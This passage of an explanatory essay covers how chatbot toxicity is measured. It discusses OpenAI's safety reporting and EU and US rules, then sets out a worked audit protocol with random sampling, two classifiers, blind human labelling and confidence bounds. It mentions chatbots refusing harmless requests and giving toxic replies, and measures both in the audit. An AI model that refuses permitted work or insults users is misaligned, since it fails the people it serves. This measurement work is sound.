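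OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Reporting both is good practice because it rules out the possibility that the model improved only by refusing more often. But the requests came from difficult cases in real use and from red teaming, so the results can't show how often an ordinary user gets a bad reply. A school district could learn from them that the new model had improved, but not whether its toxicity rate was below 1.5 percent.

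OpenAI also runs a public page of safety results, where an automatic grader checks whether replies are unsafe and a separate set of prompts tests for excessive refusals. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* explains that the company uses this page to share results on an ongoing basis. The page is therefore more useful for following a product over time than system cards, which describe a model at launch. OpenAI still chooses the prompts, the grader and the standard, so these are internal measurements rather than external audits.

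Neither EU law nor US federal law appears to require chatbot providers to measure a toxicity rate. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against attacks. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess their risks and undergo yearly independent audits. Neither act specifies a classifier, a sample or a maximum toxicity rate for chatbots. Hartmann and colleagues are right that such laws are hard to enforce unless somebody can measure harmful content, but for now companies and their auditors mostly choose how to measure it.

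### A protocol for a mid-sized chatbot

Suppose the writing chatbot sends 4 million replies in English every four weeks, and its maker has promised that no more than 1.5 percent will be toxic. An outside auditor could test that promise with about 100 hours of reading.

Before seeing any replies, the auditor and the company sign a plan. It defines a toxic reply as one that insults, demeans or threatens the user or anyone else, whether or not the user asked for it. The plan covers replies as users saw them, after all filters. It also names the classifiers, thresholds and pass rule, and commits the company to publishing the result even if the system fails.

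The company provides an index of every reply from the four weeks, and the auditor picks 20,000 at random. To check that the index is complete, the auditor searches the logs for 200 conversations, some of them rude, that it held earlier through ordinary accounts. If the company had left out a random 2 percent of conversations, the chance of finding all 200 would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 percent.

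The auditor scores the 20,000 replies with two classifiers that the company has used neither in training nor as filters. One could be a comment classifier such as Detoxify and the other a guard model with the audit's definition as its policy. The auditor pins both. People then read every reply that either classifier flagged and a random sample of the rest, together with the conversation before each reply. Two people judge each reply separately, without seeing the scores, and a third settles disagreements. The results might look like this:

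| | Replies | Read by people | Judged toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one classifier | 600 | 600 | 180 |
| Flagged by neither | 19,400 | 2,400 | 3 |

Weighting up the unflagged replies gives an estimate of 180 + 3 × (19,400 / 2,400), or about 204 toxic replies (1.02 percent).

The company passes only if the upper limit of the estimate is also at or below 1.5 percent. A simple and cautious method is to calculate a limit for each of the two rows, each with 97.5 percent confidence, and add them. Toxic replies that the classifiers flag make up at most 1.04 percent of all replies, and at most 0.37 percent of unflagged replies are toxic. The sum is 1.41 percent, with at least 95 percent confidence, so the company passes this part of the audit. If people had found five toxic replies among the 2,400 instead of three, the upper limit would have been 1.53 percent and the result inconclusive.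 The company couldn't then advertise a pass, and the auditor shouldn't keep adding replies until the company passed.

The auditor also sends the product 600 harmless requests that cautious chatbots tend to refuse, such as a villain's speech, a summary of a murder trial or an explanation of why a slur is hurtful. The plan allows a refusal rate of at most 5 percent, again including the margin of error. With 18 refusals, the rate would be 3 percent and its upper limit about 4.4 percent, so the product would pass. To catch bland replies, the people who read the 2,400 unflagged replies also mark whether each one did what the user wanted, and the auditor compares the share that did with the share in the previous audit.

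The published report should include:

- the dates, the product version, and the definition of toxicity
- the classifiers' exact versions, thresholds and policy
- the two tables of counts that lie behind the rates, for toxicity and for refusals, with their margins of error
- how often the two readers disagreed, and how many of the toxic replies users had asked for
- who paid for the audit and any other ties between the auditor and the company.

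The audit report shouldn't include users' conversations, which may be private even without names. The auditor keeps the conversations securely for as long as the company's privacy terms allow, so that a second auditor can check the labels.

A pass lasts six months, or until the company changes the model, the system prompt or the filters. If the chatbot fails, the company has 60 days to fix it and pay for a new audit with a new sample, and the school district can cancel its contract if the chatbot fails again.
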